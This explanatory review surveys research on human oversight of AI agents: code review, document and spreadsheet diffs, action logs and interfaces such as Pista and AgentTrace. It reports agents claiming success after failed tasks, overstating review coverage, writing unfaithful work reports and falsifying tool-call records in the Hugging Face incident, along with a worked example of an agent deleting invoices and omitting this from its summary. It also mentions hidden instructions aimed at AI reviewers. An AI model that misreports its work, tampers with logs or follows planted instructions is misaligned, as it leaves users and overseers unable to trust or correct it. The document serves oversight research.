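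### The case for replacing human reviewers

Monperrus (2026) argues in *The End of Code Review* that AI agents should take over most reviews. In Monperrus's account, reviews are meant to find faults, enforce standards, spread knowledge and keep a team aware of what its members are doing. Monperrus believes that agents can now do each of these faster and more cheaply than people.

Monperrus argues that having agents write code and people review it is a dead end. Agents produce plausible code whose errors are hard to see in a diff, so people approve it because it looks right and the tests pass. People also can't review code as fast as agents write it, and the growing queue puts them under pressure to approve. Developers at large organisations already spend 10 to 15 percent of their working time on reviews, and as agents improve, there are fewer faults that only a human reviewer would catch.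 Monperrus proposes that an independent agent review routine changes, while people handle high-risk changes, new designs, code for which somebody is legally accountable, and cases where the agent reports doubt.

The paper is an argument and presents no new data. It fits fairly well with what He and colleagues found at the company they studied, where AI reviews replaced some human reviews without a visible rise in reverts. But people still reviewed about two thirds of the company's pull requests, so its experience doesn't show what would happen without human review.

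### How well AI reviewers find bugs

Yang and colleagues tested AI reviewers, not people. They gave them 1,000 pull requests from open-source projects, each known to have introduced a bug, and checked whether the reviewer's first five comments identified it. The best performer was Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, which improved considerably on a model from five months earlier:

| Bugs identified | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 5 |
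|---|---|---|
| Bugs that human reviewers had caught before merging | 59.1% | 79.6% |
| Bugs that people found only after merging | 36.4% | 64.2% |
| All | 47.7% | 71.9% |

A review by Opus 5 took about ten minutes and cost about three dollars. The second row is the strongest evidence for Monperrus's position, because these bugs had all reached the shared code. The first row is evidence for keeping human reviewers, since the AI reviewer missed a fifth of the bugs they had caught. Yang and colleagues also report that humans alone catch 50 percent of the bugs, but this figure reflects the researchers' decision to take about half the bugs from each group, so it isn't a measured detection rate.

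AI reviewers also miss more bugs in large diffs. Their odds of finding a bug fell by about 41 percent for each standard deviation increase in diff size, measured on a logarithmic scale. For example, a bug they had a 72 percent chance of finding would have about a 60 percent chance of being found in a diff one standard deviation larger. They were also less likely to find bugs when a pull request mixed different kinds of change. Their odds were 2.6 times higher for bugs visible in the diff itself than for other bugs, and performance dropped by up to 25.5 percent in the company's code, where fewer bugs were visible. Splitting work into small pull requests should therefore help both human and AI reviewers.

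The AI reviewers opened the faulty file in 95.6 percent of reviews but identified the bug in only 56.2 percent. They mostly read and searched code and seldom ran it. In one case, every model accepted a line that contradicted the intended behavior stated in both a code comment and the pull request's description.

The benchmark counts only known bugs, so it doesn't measure false alarms. Opus 5 made about six comments per review, and somebody has to decide which of them matter. Yang and colleagues cite an experiment in which expert developers received AI-written reviews to help them. The developers found more minor problems but no additional serious ones, and they saved no time.

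### Giving AI reviewers the agent's working history

Luo and colleagues also tested AI reviewers, not people. They asked whether a reviewer finds more problems when it can consult the coding agent's messages, commands, failed attempts and test results as well as the diff. They collected 339 programs that agents had written for 113 tasks. A language model compared each program with a correct solution and wrote comments on its problems, 882 in all. The AI reviewers' score was the share of these problems they found:

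| Material given to the AI reviewer | Problems found |
|---|---|
| Diff and code | 23.0% |
| Diff, code and full history | 25.9% |
| Diff, code, and only the messages from the history | 29.0% |
| Diff, code, and a map linking events in the history to questions | 30.4% |

The full history helped in only four of the six combinations of coding agent and review tool, and the reviewers opened only about a tenth of it. The map worked better because it turned the history into specific things to check. In the FastAPI case, the agent had earlier failed a test about which setting takes priority. The map included a check of whether the repair still worked with nested routers, and the reviewer found the fault by running that check.

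Part of the gain may come simply from knowing what the user had asked for. The reviewers who received only the diff and code didn't get the task description, while the others could find it in the history. The description would also be easy to add to any pull request, for human reviewers as well.

### Which changes people should still review

These results support giving every change an AI review, but they don't justify removing human reviewers altogether. Yang and colleagues would skip human review only for small changes with minor consequences. Monperrus acknowledges that a reviewing model may share the blind spots of the model that wrote the code, and that somebody could hide instructions to an AI reviewer inside a pull request. There is no complete defence against such instructions.

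Users also need a review to do more than find bugs. Code can work exactly as its author intended and still do something the user would have refused. An AI reviewer that hasn't been told the bookkeeper must keep every invoice could still confirm that `remove_duplicates` runs correctly.

Monperrus's proposal relies partly on AI reviewers to pass doubtful cases to a person. This fails when the reviewers register no doubt, as when every model accepted the misleading comment. A safer rule is to select changes for human review by what they affect. Software can check whether a pull request alters a test, a payment or code that deletes files, and require a person's approval if it does. Somebody would then have to approve `remove_duplicates` before it was merged into the shared code. The rule would also have to apply before the agent ran the script on real files, because the script may already have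 deleted the invoices by the time a pull request arrives.

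## Reviewing changes to documents, spreadsheets and data

Line diffs suit code because programmers usually write one instruction per line. But a document may store a whole paragraph as one line, so if one word changes, the diff shows the entire paragraph as removed and added again. In a spreadsheet, one new formula can change the values in 500 cells. In a dataset, one rule can alter millions of rows, too many to read.

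### Tracked changes in documents

Tracked changes in word processors apply the same kind of comparison to words instead of lines. The display crosses out removed words and highlights new ones, and the author accepts or rejects each edit.

Showing users what was deleted is useful because a finished text gives no sign of what is missing. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the altered papers to several AI reviewers. Seven errors went unnoticed by every reviewer, and all seven were deletions. Litvak didn't test people, but a person who reads only the new version faces the same difficulty.

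Tracked changes show new wording, but the author still has to work out whether the meaning has changed. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (Abdulhai, White and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a student essay on self-driving cars. The student wrote that "the perks do not outweigh the persistent cons", so "perhaps" America was not ready for the cars. A Claude model making a grammar edit changed this to "the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits" and dropped "perhaps". The edit reversed the student's reason and made the conclusion firmer, but tracked changes would show only a few changed words. An author who asked for grammar corrections might well accept them all at once.

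The example comes from a comparison of 86 student essays, in which three AI models and the students revised the same drafts. The models changed the meaning significantly even when told to correct only the grammar. The comparison doesn't show how many of these changes the students would have noticed.

### How many wrong edits people accept

*Beyond the Chat* (Laban, Vig and colleagues, 2023) measured this for factual errors. Its text editor, InkSync, underlines each edit an AI model suggests, and the writer accepts or dismisses it. In the study, 35 people used InkSync to adapt a travel email to a particular reader and destination. The researchers had instructed the model to put subtle errors in about half of its suggestions.

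| Support | Wrong edits kept out or found |
|---|---|
| Accept or dismiss only | 23.4% |
| With warnings about new information and suggested web searches | 43.5% |
| With warnings and searches, then an audit by a participant | 73% |

When people had only the accept and dismiss buttons, they let through more than three quarters of the wrong edits, although every edit was short and clearly marked. A recommendation to visit a zoo reads equally well whether the zoo is open or permanently closed. Comparing two versions of the email can't reveal that the zoo has closed, because the evidence is outside the document.

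Each check outside the document took 44 seconds on average, so checking all six or so suggestions would have taken about four and a half minutes of a six-minute task. Participants checked about two. The warnings also depend on how the model labels its own edits, as adding new information or not. If it labelled the change from "perks" to "drawbacks" as a grammar correction, the author would get no warning. The percentages cover only wrong edits, so they don't show how many good suggestions people rejected.

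People can also miss errors when they rewrite a draft themselves. *How Do Novice Describers Edit AI Drafts?* (2026) studied beginners who revised AI-written audio description, the narration that tells blind viewers what is on screen. Most of them left some subtle errors in place, and wrong spatial details were especially hard to spot. In a scene from *Tangled*, one participant added an action that the draft had left out, but kept calling Rapunzel "the woman", as the draft did.

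### Damage that builds up over many edits

An agent may edit the same document many times. *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (Laban, Schnabel and Neville, 2026) measured the resulting damage by giving AI models pairs of tasks, the second of which should undo the first. For example, a model split an accounting ledger into separate files by type of expense, then merged them back into one. After ten such pairs, or 20 edits, three leading models from spring 2026 had damaged about 25 percent of the content on average.

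Newer models may do better, since scores for OpenAI's models rose from 14.7 to 71.5 percent in 16 months. Most of the damage came from occasional large failures, in which a document's score fell by at least ten percentage points in one pair of tasks. A user who finds the first few edits clean therefore learns little about the later ones. The leading models also mostly altered content rather than deleting it, so counting the entries in a ledger before and after would miss much of the damage.

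The researchers' scoring software suggests a better way to compare versions. It breaks each document into meaningful parts, such as a recipe's ingredients and steps, so changing 200 grams of butter to 0.2 kilograms counts as no change, while changing it to 800 grams counts as a serious one. This method requires separate software for each type of document. Asking a model to compare the versions is easier, but GPT 5.4's judgements agreed only moderately with the specialised scores. An AI-written summary of changes could also miss differences that the specialised software detects. The experiment had no human reviewers, so it doesn't show how much of the damage people would catch.

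### Comparing spreadsheets

Spreadsheet comparison tools can show changed values, changed formulas or both. Suppose the bookkeeper's spreadsheet lists four invoices in rows 2 to 5, with amounts in column B. The total is 1,100 because its formula, `=SUM(B2:B4)`, leaves out the last invoice. The agent corrects the formula to `=SUM(B2:B5)`, which gives 1,350.

The agent could instead have typed the number 1,350 into the cell. A comparison of values would look the same in both cases, but the typed number would stay at 1,350 if the bookkeeper later changed an invoice. A comparison of formulas would reveal the problem.

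Now suppose the agent also sorts the suppliers alphabetically but forgets to move the amounts with them:

| Row | Supplier before | Supplier after | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Landlord | Cleaner | 900 |
| 3 | Courier | Courier | 80 |
| 4 | Printer | Landlord | 120 |
| 5 | Cleaner | Printer | 250 |
| 6 | Total | Total | 1,350 |

The spreadsheet now records the landlord's invoice as 120 instead of 900, but the total is still right. Each comparison gives a different picture of the sort:

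| Comparison | What it shows here | A fault it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Cell values | Three supplier names changed | A typed number that replaces a formula with the same result |
| Formulas | No change | A wrong name or amount typed into a cell |
| Grand total | 1,350 before and after | Errors that cancel out |
| Totals by supplier | Landlord 900 to 120, cleaner 250 to 900, printer 120 to 250 | Swapped amounts on two invoices from one supplier |

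The cell comparison marks the changed names, but a bookkeeper could easily take them for the result of an ordinary sort. The grand total stays the same because the changes for the landlord, cleaner and printer cancel out (−780 + 650 + 130 = 0). Totals by supplier reveal the error because it moved money between suppliers. Choosing useful groups for such totals requires knowing which mistakes would matter.

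Formula comparisons also help only people who can read the formulas. *Anatomy of a Spreadsheet Failure, Analysing the EuSpRIG Horror Story Corpus* (2026) argues that AI makes a spreadsheet's hidden structure harder to inspect, because users can generate formulas without understanding them.

### Pista: inspecting each step as it happens

Pista, an agent that works inside Microsoft Excel, pauses when it changes data or a calculation, or makes a decision that affects later steps. At each pause, the user sees the formula, the cells involved and an explanation, and can ask questions or correct the step. If the correction affects later steps, Pista redoes them in a new branch and keeps the old version for comparison.

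Sabouri, Saghi and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing and Controlling AI Agent Actions in Spreadsheets*, first tried a simpler version of their tool with eight people, who used it to plan orders for a food warehouse. The tool paused at each step and highlighted every affected cell. Four participants said the highlighted values hid the calculation behind them. Five hesitated to correct a step because they couldn't predict what would change later, and all eight wanted help knowing what to question.

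The researchers' "semantic diff" shows the operation behind a change instead of everything it altered. If one lookup formula fills 500 cells, the user reads one formula. This is much quicker, but it can hide exceptions. A correct formula that looks up suppliers by name may still fail for three suppliers whose names are misspelled.

Sixteen people, most of them graduate students, then completed one financial task with Pista and another with an ordinary agent, which edited the spreadsheet directly and wrote a summary.

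| Average | Pista | Ordinary agent |
|---|---|---|
| Task requirements met | 53% | 50% |
| Problems found per session | 2.12 | 1.75 |
| Words per prompt | 12.9 | 27.6 |
| Points made when explaining what the agent did | 4.38 | 2.94 |

Sabouri and colleagues report statistical significance only for the last two of these differences. Participants clearly understood more of what Pista had done, but they found only about one extra problem for every three sessions. The count includes problems that the tool pointed out. Because the total number of problems is unknown, the count can't be converted to a detection rate.

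One participant said they checked a rule for colouring cells only because Pista's explanation drew their attention to it. Five said Pista's editable list of requirements, which appears before the work starts, revealed discrepancies they would otherwise have missed.

### Whether taking part beats reviewing afterwards

Sabouri and colleagues conclude that meaningful oversight requires people to take part in decisions as the agent makes them, and that better review afterwards is not enough. They argue that mistakes are easier to recognise at the step where they occur, before later calculations hide them. Users who follow each step can also compare it with what they would have done.

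This is plausible, but the experiment doesn't establish it. With the ordinary agent, people had only a summary and the finished spreadsheet to review. A fairer test would give a second group the same formulas and explanations after the work was done. The claim that later review would have missed certain errors is based on what participants said. The difference in problems found was also small, and 16 people are too few to tell whether it was real.

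The InkSync results suggest that later review helps a good deal, even when people can check each edit as it appears. People who could do so kept out 43.5 percent of the wrong edits, and a later audit raised the total to 73 percent. So the audit caught roughly half of the wrong edits that remained, perhaps because the auditor had no other task.

Participating also takes time. Sabouri and colleagues designed both tasks to fit within 15 minutes but don't report how long people took with each agent. In Kumar and colleagues' test of the Excel plan mode, people took an average of 10.4 minutes with it and 8.8 without it. Only six of the 24 participants chose to run part of the plan and inspect the result before continuing. Pista pauses by default, which probably gets more people to check, but a bookkeeper may lose patience with the pauses on a long job.

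People may also start to check less. One participant trusted Pista more and so "didn't feel the need to be as thorough". Sabouri and colleagues regard this trust as well founded because it came from checking. But each person used Pista for only one short session, so the study does not show whether they would keep checking once they trusted it.

### Reviewing changes to large datasets

When a rule changes a million rows, a tool can report how many rows changed and show a sample. If the rule is wrong for a fraction p of the rows, a random sample of n rows includes at least one error with probability 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. With one error per thousand rows, a sample of 20 has about a 2 percent chance of including one. For a 95 percent chance, the user would have to read about 3,000 rows. Grouping the changes by type and showing a few from each group would make rare errors easier to find, if those errors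 fall into their own group.

The user also has to recognise the error. If an agent reads the date 3/4/2026 as 4 March instead of 3 April, the converted row looks normal. The number of rows and the sum of the invoices stay the same, although the totals for March and April may change.

A program that runs without an error message can still give a wrong answer. *Can Coding Agents Reproduce Official Statistics?* (2026) tested agents on European statistics under four conditions. Even in the best of these, 18 of the 87 programs that ran gave the wrong answer, often because the units or the shape of the table were wrong. *Fail Loudly* (2026) found such silent errors in 41.8 percent of the substantive results from one data-analysis system, and in 28.1 percent of those from a system that checked its inputs and results as it worked.

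These studies measure how often agents make mistakes, not how often people catch them. No user study described here measures how well people find a faulty rule from changed-row summaries, samples or before-and-after totals. *AdaLens* (2026) had 12 students try a display for following long data analyses, but the study was designed to assess usability.

### How well people check AI data analysis

The closest evidence is a study by Gu, Shang and colleagues (2023), *How Do Analysts Understand and Verify AI-Assisted Data Analyses?*, in which 22 people with data-analysis experience checked an AI assistant's finished analyses. Participants could inspect the code, an explanation and the data at each stage, and could work at their own pace. They had already done a practice task with a deliberate error, so they knew to be careful.

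They made 52 checks, 39 of them on faulty analyses. The published sequences of their work show that they noticed a possible problem in 28 of the 39 faulty analyses and 6 of the 13 correct ones. Some of the problems they noticed in the faulty analyses may not have been the real ones, so the detection rate was probably no higher than 72 percent, even under these favourable conditions. People may check less in ordinary work. A participant in *It's like a rubber duck that talks back* (2024) tried to verify everything but found this time-consuming and "not always possible or feasible".

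One of the errors in the study by Gu and colleagues resembles the unchanged invoice total. The AI calculated a table of percentages in the wrong direction, so the rows added up to 100 instead of the columns. A finance manager checked whether the percentages added up to 100 and noticed no problem. In another task, the AI listed the top-rated Nivea products but left out those sold as "Nivea Men". The result looked complete, but some participants found the omission by going back to the original data.

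People often noticed errors faster when the AI stated its assumptions, for example that a column headed "2021" held a hotel's rank in that year. This could help with a common type of mistake, since 56 percent of the agents' recurring mistakes in *MUSE* (2026), a study of interfaces for data-science agents, involved unverified assumptions about how the data was organised. For the bookkeeper, a useful line might be "Assumes that invoices with the same supplier and amount are duplicates". But participants in the study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues caught no more wrong answers when the display listed the AI's assumptions.

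Detection rates can also be low when people work alongside agents on a real project. *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (2026) traced who found each error while a person and several agents ran three experiments. The person detected 12, 12 and 26 percent of the errors introduced by one group of agents. The person could have found more, but other agents sometimes corrected an error first.

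## Action logs and the agent's own account of its work

Comparing two versions of a file shows what changed, but not which action made the change. To find that out, a user can check the action log or the agent's own account of its work, though the two don't always agree.

### What a log entry contains

In *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems*, Gruber and Hilgert (2026) examined the files that OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant, leaves on a computer. OpenClaw runs on the user's machine, where it can run commands, control a browser and send messages. For each tool call, it stores the tool's name, an identifier, the arguments (details the agent supplies, such as a command), the result, the time and whether there was an error. For commands, it may also store the duration and the exit code, which indicates whether the command finished normally.

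In the invoice case, the entry for the deletions might look like this, with two useful additions at the end:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Time | 14:32:07 |
| Tool and identifier | Run command, call 231 |
| Arguments | `rm rent-{02..12}.pdf` |
| Result | No output, no error, exit code 0 |
| Duration | 4 milliseconds |
| Permission used | Automatic approval for file changes in this folder |
| Screenshot | None |

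The command `rm` deletes files, and the curly brackets stand for the numbers 02 to 12, so this line deletes the rent invoices for February to December. The permission field shows that the software never asked the bookkeeper for permission. The log would need a screenshot to record a click, but not to record a command.

### Three accounts of the same step

Besides the log, the agent may comment on its work as it goes, and a model usually writes a summary at the end. The deletions might appear in the three accounts as follows:

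| Account | Written by | What the bookkeeper would read |
|---|---|---|
| Action log | The software around the agent | `rm rent-{02..12}.pdf`, exit code 0 |
| Commentary | The agent, during the work | "Removing duplicate invoices." |
| Summary | The agent or another model, afterwards | "The folder is tidy, the totals are correct and I've emailed the supplier." |

The log entry is exact, but it doesn't include the agent's reason for deleting the files. Exit code 0 means only that the command ran normally, not that deleting the files was right. The reason given in the commentary, that the files were duplicates, is false. Everything in the summary is true, but it leaves out the deletions.

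Commentary may also match the agent's reasoning less closely than it appears to. OpenClaw stores whatever reasoning the model's provider sends, but Gruber and Hilgert found that the providers of leading models such as Claude and Gemini send summaries instead of the full text. With some models, OpenClaw passes only the final reply to the user and leaves the reasoning and tool calls in a file on disk, so a user who reads only the chat sees the least informative of the three accounts.

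### Why a report of success is weak evidence

*CURA* (Kumar, Tayebati et al., 2026) ran a computer-use agent on 361 tasks in ordinary desktop programs. The agent completed 290 and failed 71. In 64 of the 71 failures (90 percent), it ended by claiming success, and in 61 of those 64 it mentioned no obstacle. In six of the other seven failures the agent ran out of steps, and in the last one a content filter stopped it.

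The agent also claimed success in 267 of the 290 tasks it completed, or 92 percent, so it was almost as likely to claim success when it had failed as when it had succeeded. Before reading the final message, a user could put the probability that a task had succeeded at 290/361, or 80.3 percent. A claim of success raises this only to 267/331, or 80.7 percent.

The agent's claims were least reliable after long runs, which are also the hardest for a user to check. Claims it made within ten steps were right 88 percent of the time, compared with 41 percent for claims it made after more than fifty steps.

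The researchers' instructions may have discouraged admissions of failure. The instructions were to declare failure only after an unrecoverable error and not to question an earlier check of whether the task was possible. That check had wrongly judged seven impossible tasks to be possible. In four of them, the agent wrote in its reasoning that the task was impossible, then deferred to the check and claimed success. The researchers also counted partly completed tasks as failures. A weaker agent declared failure 142 times on the same tasks, so agents don't always hide failure. However, more than half of the weaker agent's success claims were false.

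*Experience Rot* (2026) reports a similar pattern in agents that relied on out-of-date experience of their tools. In one condition, the agent's final reply reported the task as done in 347 of 348 failed runs, although the researchers identified such replies only by searching for words like "updated" and "successfully".

### Reports that the log contradicts

Some false reports are easy to expose. If an agent says it has read every invoice, a user can compare that claim with the list of files it opened.

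*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) made this comparison for agents built on twelve models. Each agent had to review a set of files, such as the code of a billing service, and state how it had scoped the review. The researchers counted a file as covered if the agent had seen even one line that appeared nowhere else. Even by this lenient standard, 774 of the 1,140 reviews (68 percent) missed at least one file.

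| What the agent reported | Share of the 774 incomplete reviews |
|---|---|
| It had reviewed everything | 52.8% |
| Nothing about the gap | 27.5% |
| It had not covered every file | 19.6% |

The researchers had planted faults in the files. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58 percent of these faults, compared with 32 percent for agents that had opened every file. Agents that admitted a gap missed even more, 77 percent, but their users had a warning.

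Smyth and colleagues designed the tasks to require thorough reading, partly because simpler ones didn't reliably produce the problem, so the rates are probably higher than in everyday work. The comparison is simple enough to build into a product, which could show "Opened 150 of 240 invoices" beside the agent's claim to have read them all.

### True actions and false conclusions

A report is harder to check when the agent did the work it describes but draws the wrong conclusion from it. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) compared 435 reports from real programming sessions with the records of those sessions and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 162 of the reports (37 percent). In a separate set of 339 claims that agents admitted were wrong after users challenged them, 69 percent overstated what the work had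 achieved.

In three of their cases, the agent had done real work:

- **"All clean."** An agent ran a program that checks code, but kept only the lines of output containing the word "Checked". These showed that the check had run, not that it had found no errors. A later check found a formatting error.
- **"Deployed and healthy."** An agent uploaded a repair to a live service and cited a successful health check. The check had tested the previous version, and the new one hadn't started.
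- **"Done."** An agent merged some changes, passed 225 tests and uploaded the result to the wrong place. The pull request that the user had asked it to update stayed as it was.

A user who skimmed the log in the third case would see a merge, passing tests and a successful upload, which all seem to support the agent's report. To spot the mistake, they would have to compare the upload's destination with the one they requested.

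A report counted towards the 37 percent if even one of its claims was false or unsupported, so the figure doesn't show how serious the errors were. The sessions came from early adopters working on public projects, so the rate may differ elsewhere. When users challenged a false claim, resolving it took a median of three further messages from the user and nearly six minutes of recorded agent time.

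Yang and colleagues suggest that an agent should report what it checked, under which conditions, and what remains unverified. The bookkeeper's agent could have written, "Deleted 11 invoices with the same supplier and amount as another. I did not compare the dates." The researchers haven't tested whether such reports improve people's decisions, but this one would give the bookkeeper an obvious reason to object.

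### Whether the log is complete

An agent's own reports are unreliable, so it seems sensible to rely on the log instead. This assumes that the log is complete and accurate, that somebody reads it, and that the fault shows in it.

A complete log of tool calls can still omit most of what happened. If the agent runs a clean-up script that deletes eleven files, the log entry may show only `python3 tidy_invoices.py`, which is no more informative than the approval request. A separate record of file changes would list all eleven deletions, whichever command caused them.

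The agent's choices also affect what the log contains. In the "All clean" case, the agent filtered the checking program's output, so the log contained only the lines it kept. Nothing suggests that the agent meant to hide the error.

Log entries may also disappear. Gruber and Hilgert found that OpenClaw deletes its general runtime logs after 24 hours, though it keeps the fuller session transcripts. When a user deletes a session, OpenClaw renames the transcript instead of erasing it. OpenClaw doesn't keep a permanent copy of everything the model read at each turn, and it may not record changes the user makes to a file outside the agent.

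### Whether the log is true

Ordinary software writes the log, so the model can't misdescribe a command there as it can in a summary. But someone could alter the log afterwards. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of ways to record what agents do, reports that the published descriptions of the logging systems it reviews mention no protection against later changes. Users of those systems therefore have to trust whoever holds the log.

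Agents may tamper with records. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, examined an attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. About 7 percent of the transcripts they evaluated contained some falsified records of tool calls. The falsification was small in scale, and the agents' stated aim was to fool an automated scorer, not people. Still, the incident shows that software shouldn't keep the only copy of a log where the agent can change it.

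A second record can help reveal tampering. Gruber and Hilgert point out that if a tool call appears in OpenClaw's runtime log but not in the session transcript, somebody may have edited the transcript. This check works only while the runtime log still exists.

### Whether anybody reads the log

Most of the developers Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed ignored the log or only skimmed it. Software could read it instead. Yang and colleagues built a detector that compares each claim in a report with the session record. It found 87 percent of the false or unsupported claims, and 91 percent of its alarms were correct. When simply asked to look for such claims, the same model found 60 percent, and 79 percent of its alarms were correct.

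This kind of detector checks whether a report is accurate, not whether the user wanted the actions. It might find nothing wrong in the invoice case, because every statement in the closing message is true.

Another approach is to make the log easier for people to read. *What Did It Actually Do?* (Peng and Li, 2026) presents AgentTrace, an interface designed for this purpose after interviews with 16 people about OpenClaw and similar agents. The interviewees ranged from non-technical users to experts who had installed such agents for real work, and not all had used OpenClaw.

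Twelve of the 16 interviewees sensed that the agents were risky but couldn't explain what a "skill" might do. Skills are add-ons for OpenClaw, and some interviewees didn't know whether a skill ran code or just gave the agent instructions. Several had expected the agent to ask before each important step. They thought of documents and access keys as sensitive, but overlooked browser data, system settings and programs left running in the background.

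Interviewees also doubted they could tell what an agent had changed or whether uninstalling it would remove everything. One worried that "afterward I may have no idea what else it changed". They wanted a way to reconstruct what had happened, not just more warnings beforehand.

### The five parts of AgentTrace

AgentTrace organises the record of a finished task into five linked views. Applied to the invoices, they might show the following:

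| View | What it shows | Invoice example |
|---|---|---|
| Timeline | Steps in order, with details on request | Sorted 229 invoices, deleted 11, corrected three totals, sent an email |
| Resources touched | Files, accounts, programs and services the agent used | Shared folder, spreadsheet, email account |
| Permission history | What allowed each action, and under which account | Deletions ran under automatic approval |
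| Origin of actions | The instruction, document or earlier step behind each action | The request to tidy the folder, then the agent's search for duplicates |
| Lasting side effects | What remains changed after the task | Eleven files missing, one email sent |

The last view may be the most useful here because it separates the deletions from the many steps that no longer matter. The origin view is harder to build because a log can show that the agent read a document before it acted, but this doesn't prove that the document caused the action.

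Peng and Li tested a mock-up of AgentTrace with 12 people who hadn't taken part in the interviews. The participants reviewed three finished tasks: getting a Python program to run, installing a skill, and setting up a service on the user's computer. The tasks contained risky actions that were easy to miss, such as changing system settings or leaving a program running. Participants reviewed every task both with AgentTrace and with a chat-style summary and a simplified log.

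| Average result | Summary and simple log | AgentTrace |
|---|---|---|
| Factual questions answered correctly | 61.3% | 84.7% |
| Risky actions identified (out of 5) | 2.1 | 3.8 |
| Quality of plan for cleaning up (out of 4) | 1.6 | 3.4 |
| Felt they understood what happened (out of 7) | 3.6 | 5.9 |
| Felt in control (out of 7) | 3.4 | 5.8 |
| Confident in judging safety (out of 7) | 3.1 | 5.4 |

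All six differences were statistically significant. With AgentTrace, people found about three quarters of the risky actions instead of two fifths. They also made more specific cleanup plans, naming particular settings or programs instead of proposing to "remove the files". They found the timeline, permission history and lasting side effects most helpful, but some struggled with the origin view.

The test probably overstates how well AgentTrace would work in ordinary use. The researchers wrote the scenarios themselves, and the risks they included, such as changed settings and open network connections, were the kinds of action the interface was designed to highlight. Each participant also saw every scenario twice, though the researchers varied the order. They don't report how long participants took or how often participants flagged harmless actions. Because the researchers asked participants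 to inspect the tasks, the results don't show how many users would open AgentTrace after a task that seemed to go well.

### Whether the fault shows in the log

Even a careful reader may not recognise an unwanted action. A bookkeeper who understands the command `rm rent-{02..12}.pdf` and knows that each month's invoice matters would be alarmed to see it in the log, but a colleague who thinks the files are copies would take it for a routine clean-up.

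Omissions are harder to find because a skipped step leaves no log entry. In the file reviews that Smyth and colleagues studied, the logs contained nothing about the unread files, so somebody had to compare the files opened with the files requested.

A missing check can be just as important an omission. In one set of 350 runs in *Experience Rot*, many agents made changes using an outdated method. When they didn't read the result back, 183 of 184 runs failed, and when they did, 94 of 97 succeeded. So a user could learn more by looking for a check after an important change than by reading the agent's claim that the change worked.

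### What logs can do after an incident

A log can help people work out who or what was responsible for harm, even if nobody read it in time to prevent that harm. *Defensible Design for OpenClaw* (2026) argues that the record should let people determine what the agent saw, how it reached its decision, what authority it used and which outside components influenced it. Without this information, investigators may be unable to tell an agent's own mistake from manipulation. For example, the entry for deleting the landlord's files would look the same whether the agent made a mistake or followed instructions hidden in a supplier's invoice. The earlier entries, including the invoice's text, would provide the evidence of manipulation.

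Gruber and Hilgert trace each action back to a user's message, a stored memory, a scheduled task or the agent's own reasoning. They classify it as directly instructed, inferred from an ambiguous instruction, started by the agent itself or impossible to determine. Deleting the rent invoices counts as inferred, since the agent interpreted "tidy" as permission to remove files. The classification would show that the bookkeeper never explicitly asked for the deletions, but it wouldn't settle whether the bookkeeper, the agent's developer or somebody else should bear the loss.

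Investigators have to read action logs carefully. When OpenClaw's main agent delegates a job to a subagent, the subagent's transcript labels the instruction as coming from the "user", although the main agent wrote it. Rerunning the agent may not explain an earlier decision, because a model can act differently on the same input.

The Hugging Face investigation shows that logs can reveal a lot about a complicated event. OpenAI gave Wijk and colleagues over a thousand transcripts, which helped them reconstruct how about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated and how roughly 700 had joined the attack, though they had to estimate some of the times. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, wants investigators not only to have transcripts but also to be able to run the models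 themselves, interview staff and search the training data for similar behaviour.

Logs also help users repair mistakes. *Security, Privacy, and Ethical Risks in OpenClaw* (2026) argues that the record should make it possible to trace a mistake to the step that introduced it. The bookkeeper could then correct the rule for identifying duplicates before using the agent again. The log doesn't contain the deleted invoices, but it lists their eleven file names, so the bookkeeper can look for them in a backup or ask the landlord for copies.

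## How much detail to show

A log of one long run can hold hundreds of entries, far more than most users will read, so designers must choose which to show. Too brief a summary can obscure an unwanted action, but users may also miss important entries if the screen shows too many.

### Four choices behind "detail"

"Detail" sounds like a single setting that goes up or down, but it covers at least four separate choices:

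- How much work each line stands for: one command, a step such as removing duplicates, or the whole task.
- Whether the display gives the agent's reasons or only its actions.
- Whether it includes assumptions and gaps, such as what the agent took for granted, what it couldn't find and what it skipped.
- Whether the user learns of an action before it happens, while it happens or after the work is finished.

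A display can show a lot of detail about one thing and little about another. A scrolling list of commands shows very small steps but usually no assumptions. The sentence "I treated invoices with the same supplier and amount as duplicates" describes no individual action, yet it would explain the missing rent invoices better than the list would. Timing is a separate matter, since the line "Delete 11 rent invoices" is only a record unless it appears before the deletion, when it can serve as a warning.

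### The invoice run at three levels

Here is how a display might report one stretch of the invoice run, in which the agent sorts 229 files and deletes eleven:

| Each line covers | What the bookkeeper reads | Fault it reveals |
|---|---|---|
| The whole task | "Tidied the folder: 229 invoices sorted, 11 removed" | Files are gone that the bookkeeper expected to keep |
| One step | "Deleted 11 rent invoices, February to December, as duplicates of January's" | The agent mistook separate bills for copies |
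| One action | 229 lines about renamed files, then `rm rent-{02..12}.pdf` | The files didn't go to the recycle bin, because `rm` deletes them outright |

The smallest steps leave out some information that the larger ones include. The agent's reason appears only in the middle row. The totals in the top row account for all 240 invoices, whereas someone reading 230 separate lines would have to count. The top row works only because it mentions the removals. The agent's real closing message also covered the whole task in one sentence, but it left out the removals.

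### A model from human-factors research

Human-factors researchers, who study how people work with machines, have long asked how much a machine should reveal about itself. Many of them use the Situation awareness-based Agent Transparency model, which the US Army Research Laboratory published in 2014. Situation awareness means noticing what is happening, understanding it and anticipating what comes next. The model has three matching levels, each of which includes the ones before it:

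| Level | What the display adds | In the invoice case |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | What the agent is doing and trying to achieve | "Removing duplicate invoices" |
| 2 | Why | "These 11 have the same supplier and amount as January's rent invoice" |
| 3 | What it expects to happen, often with its uncertainty | "The folder will hold 229 invoices" |

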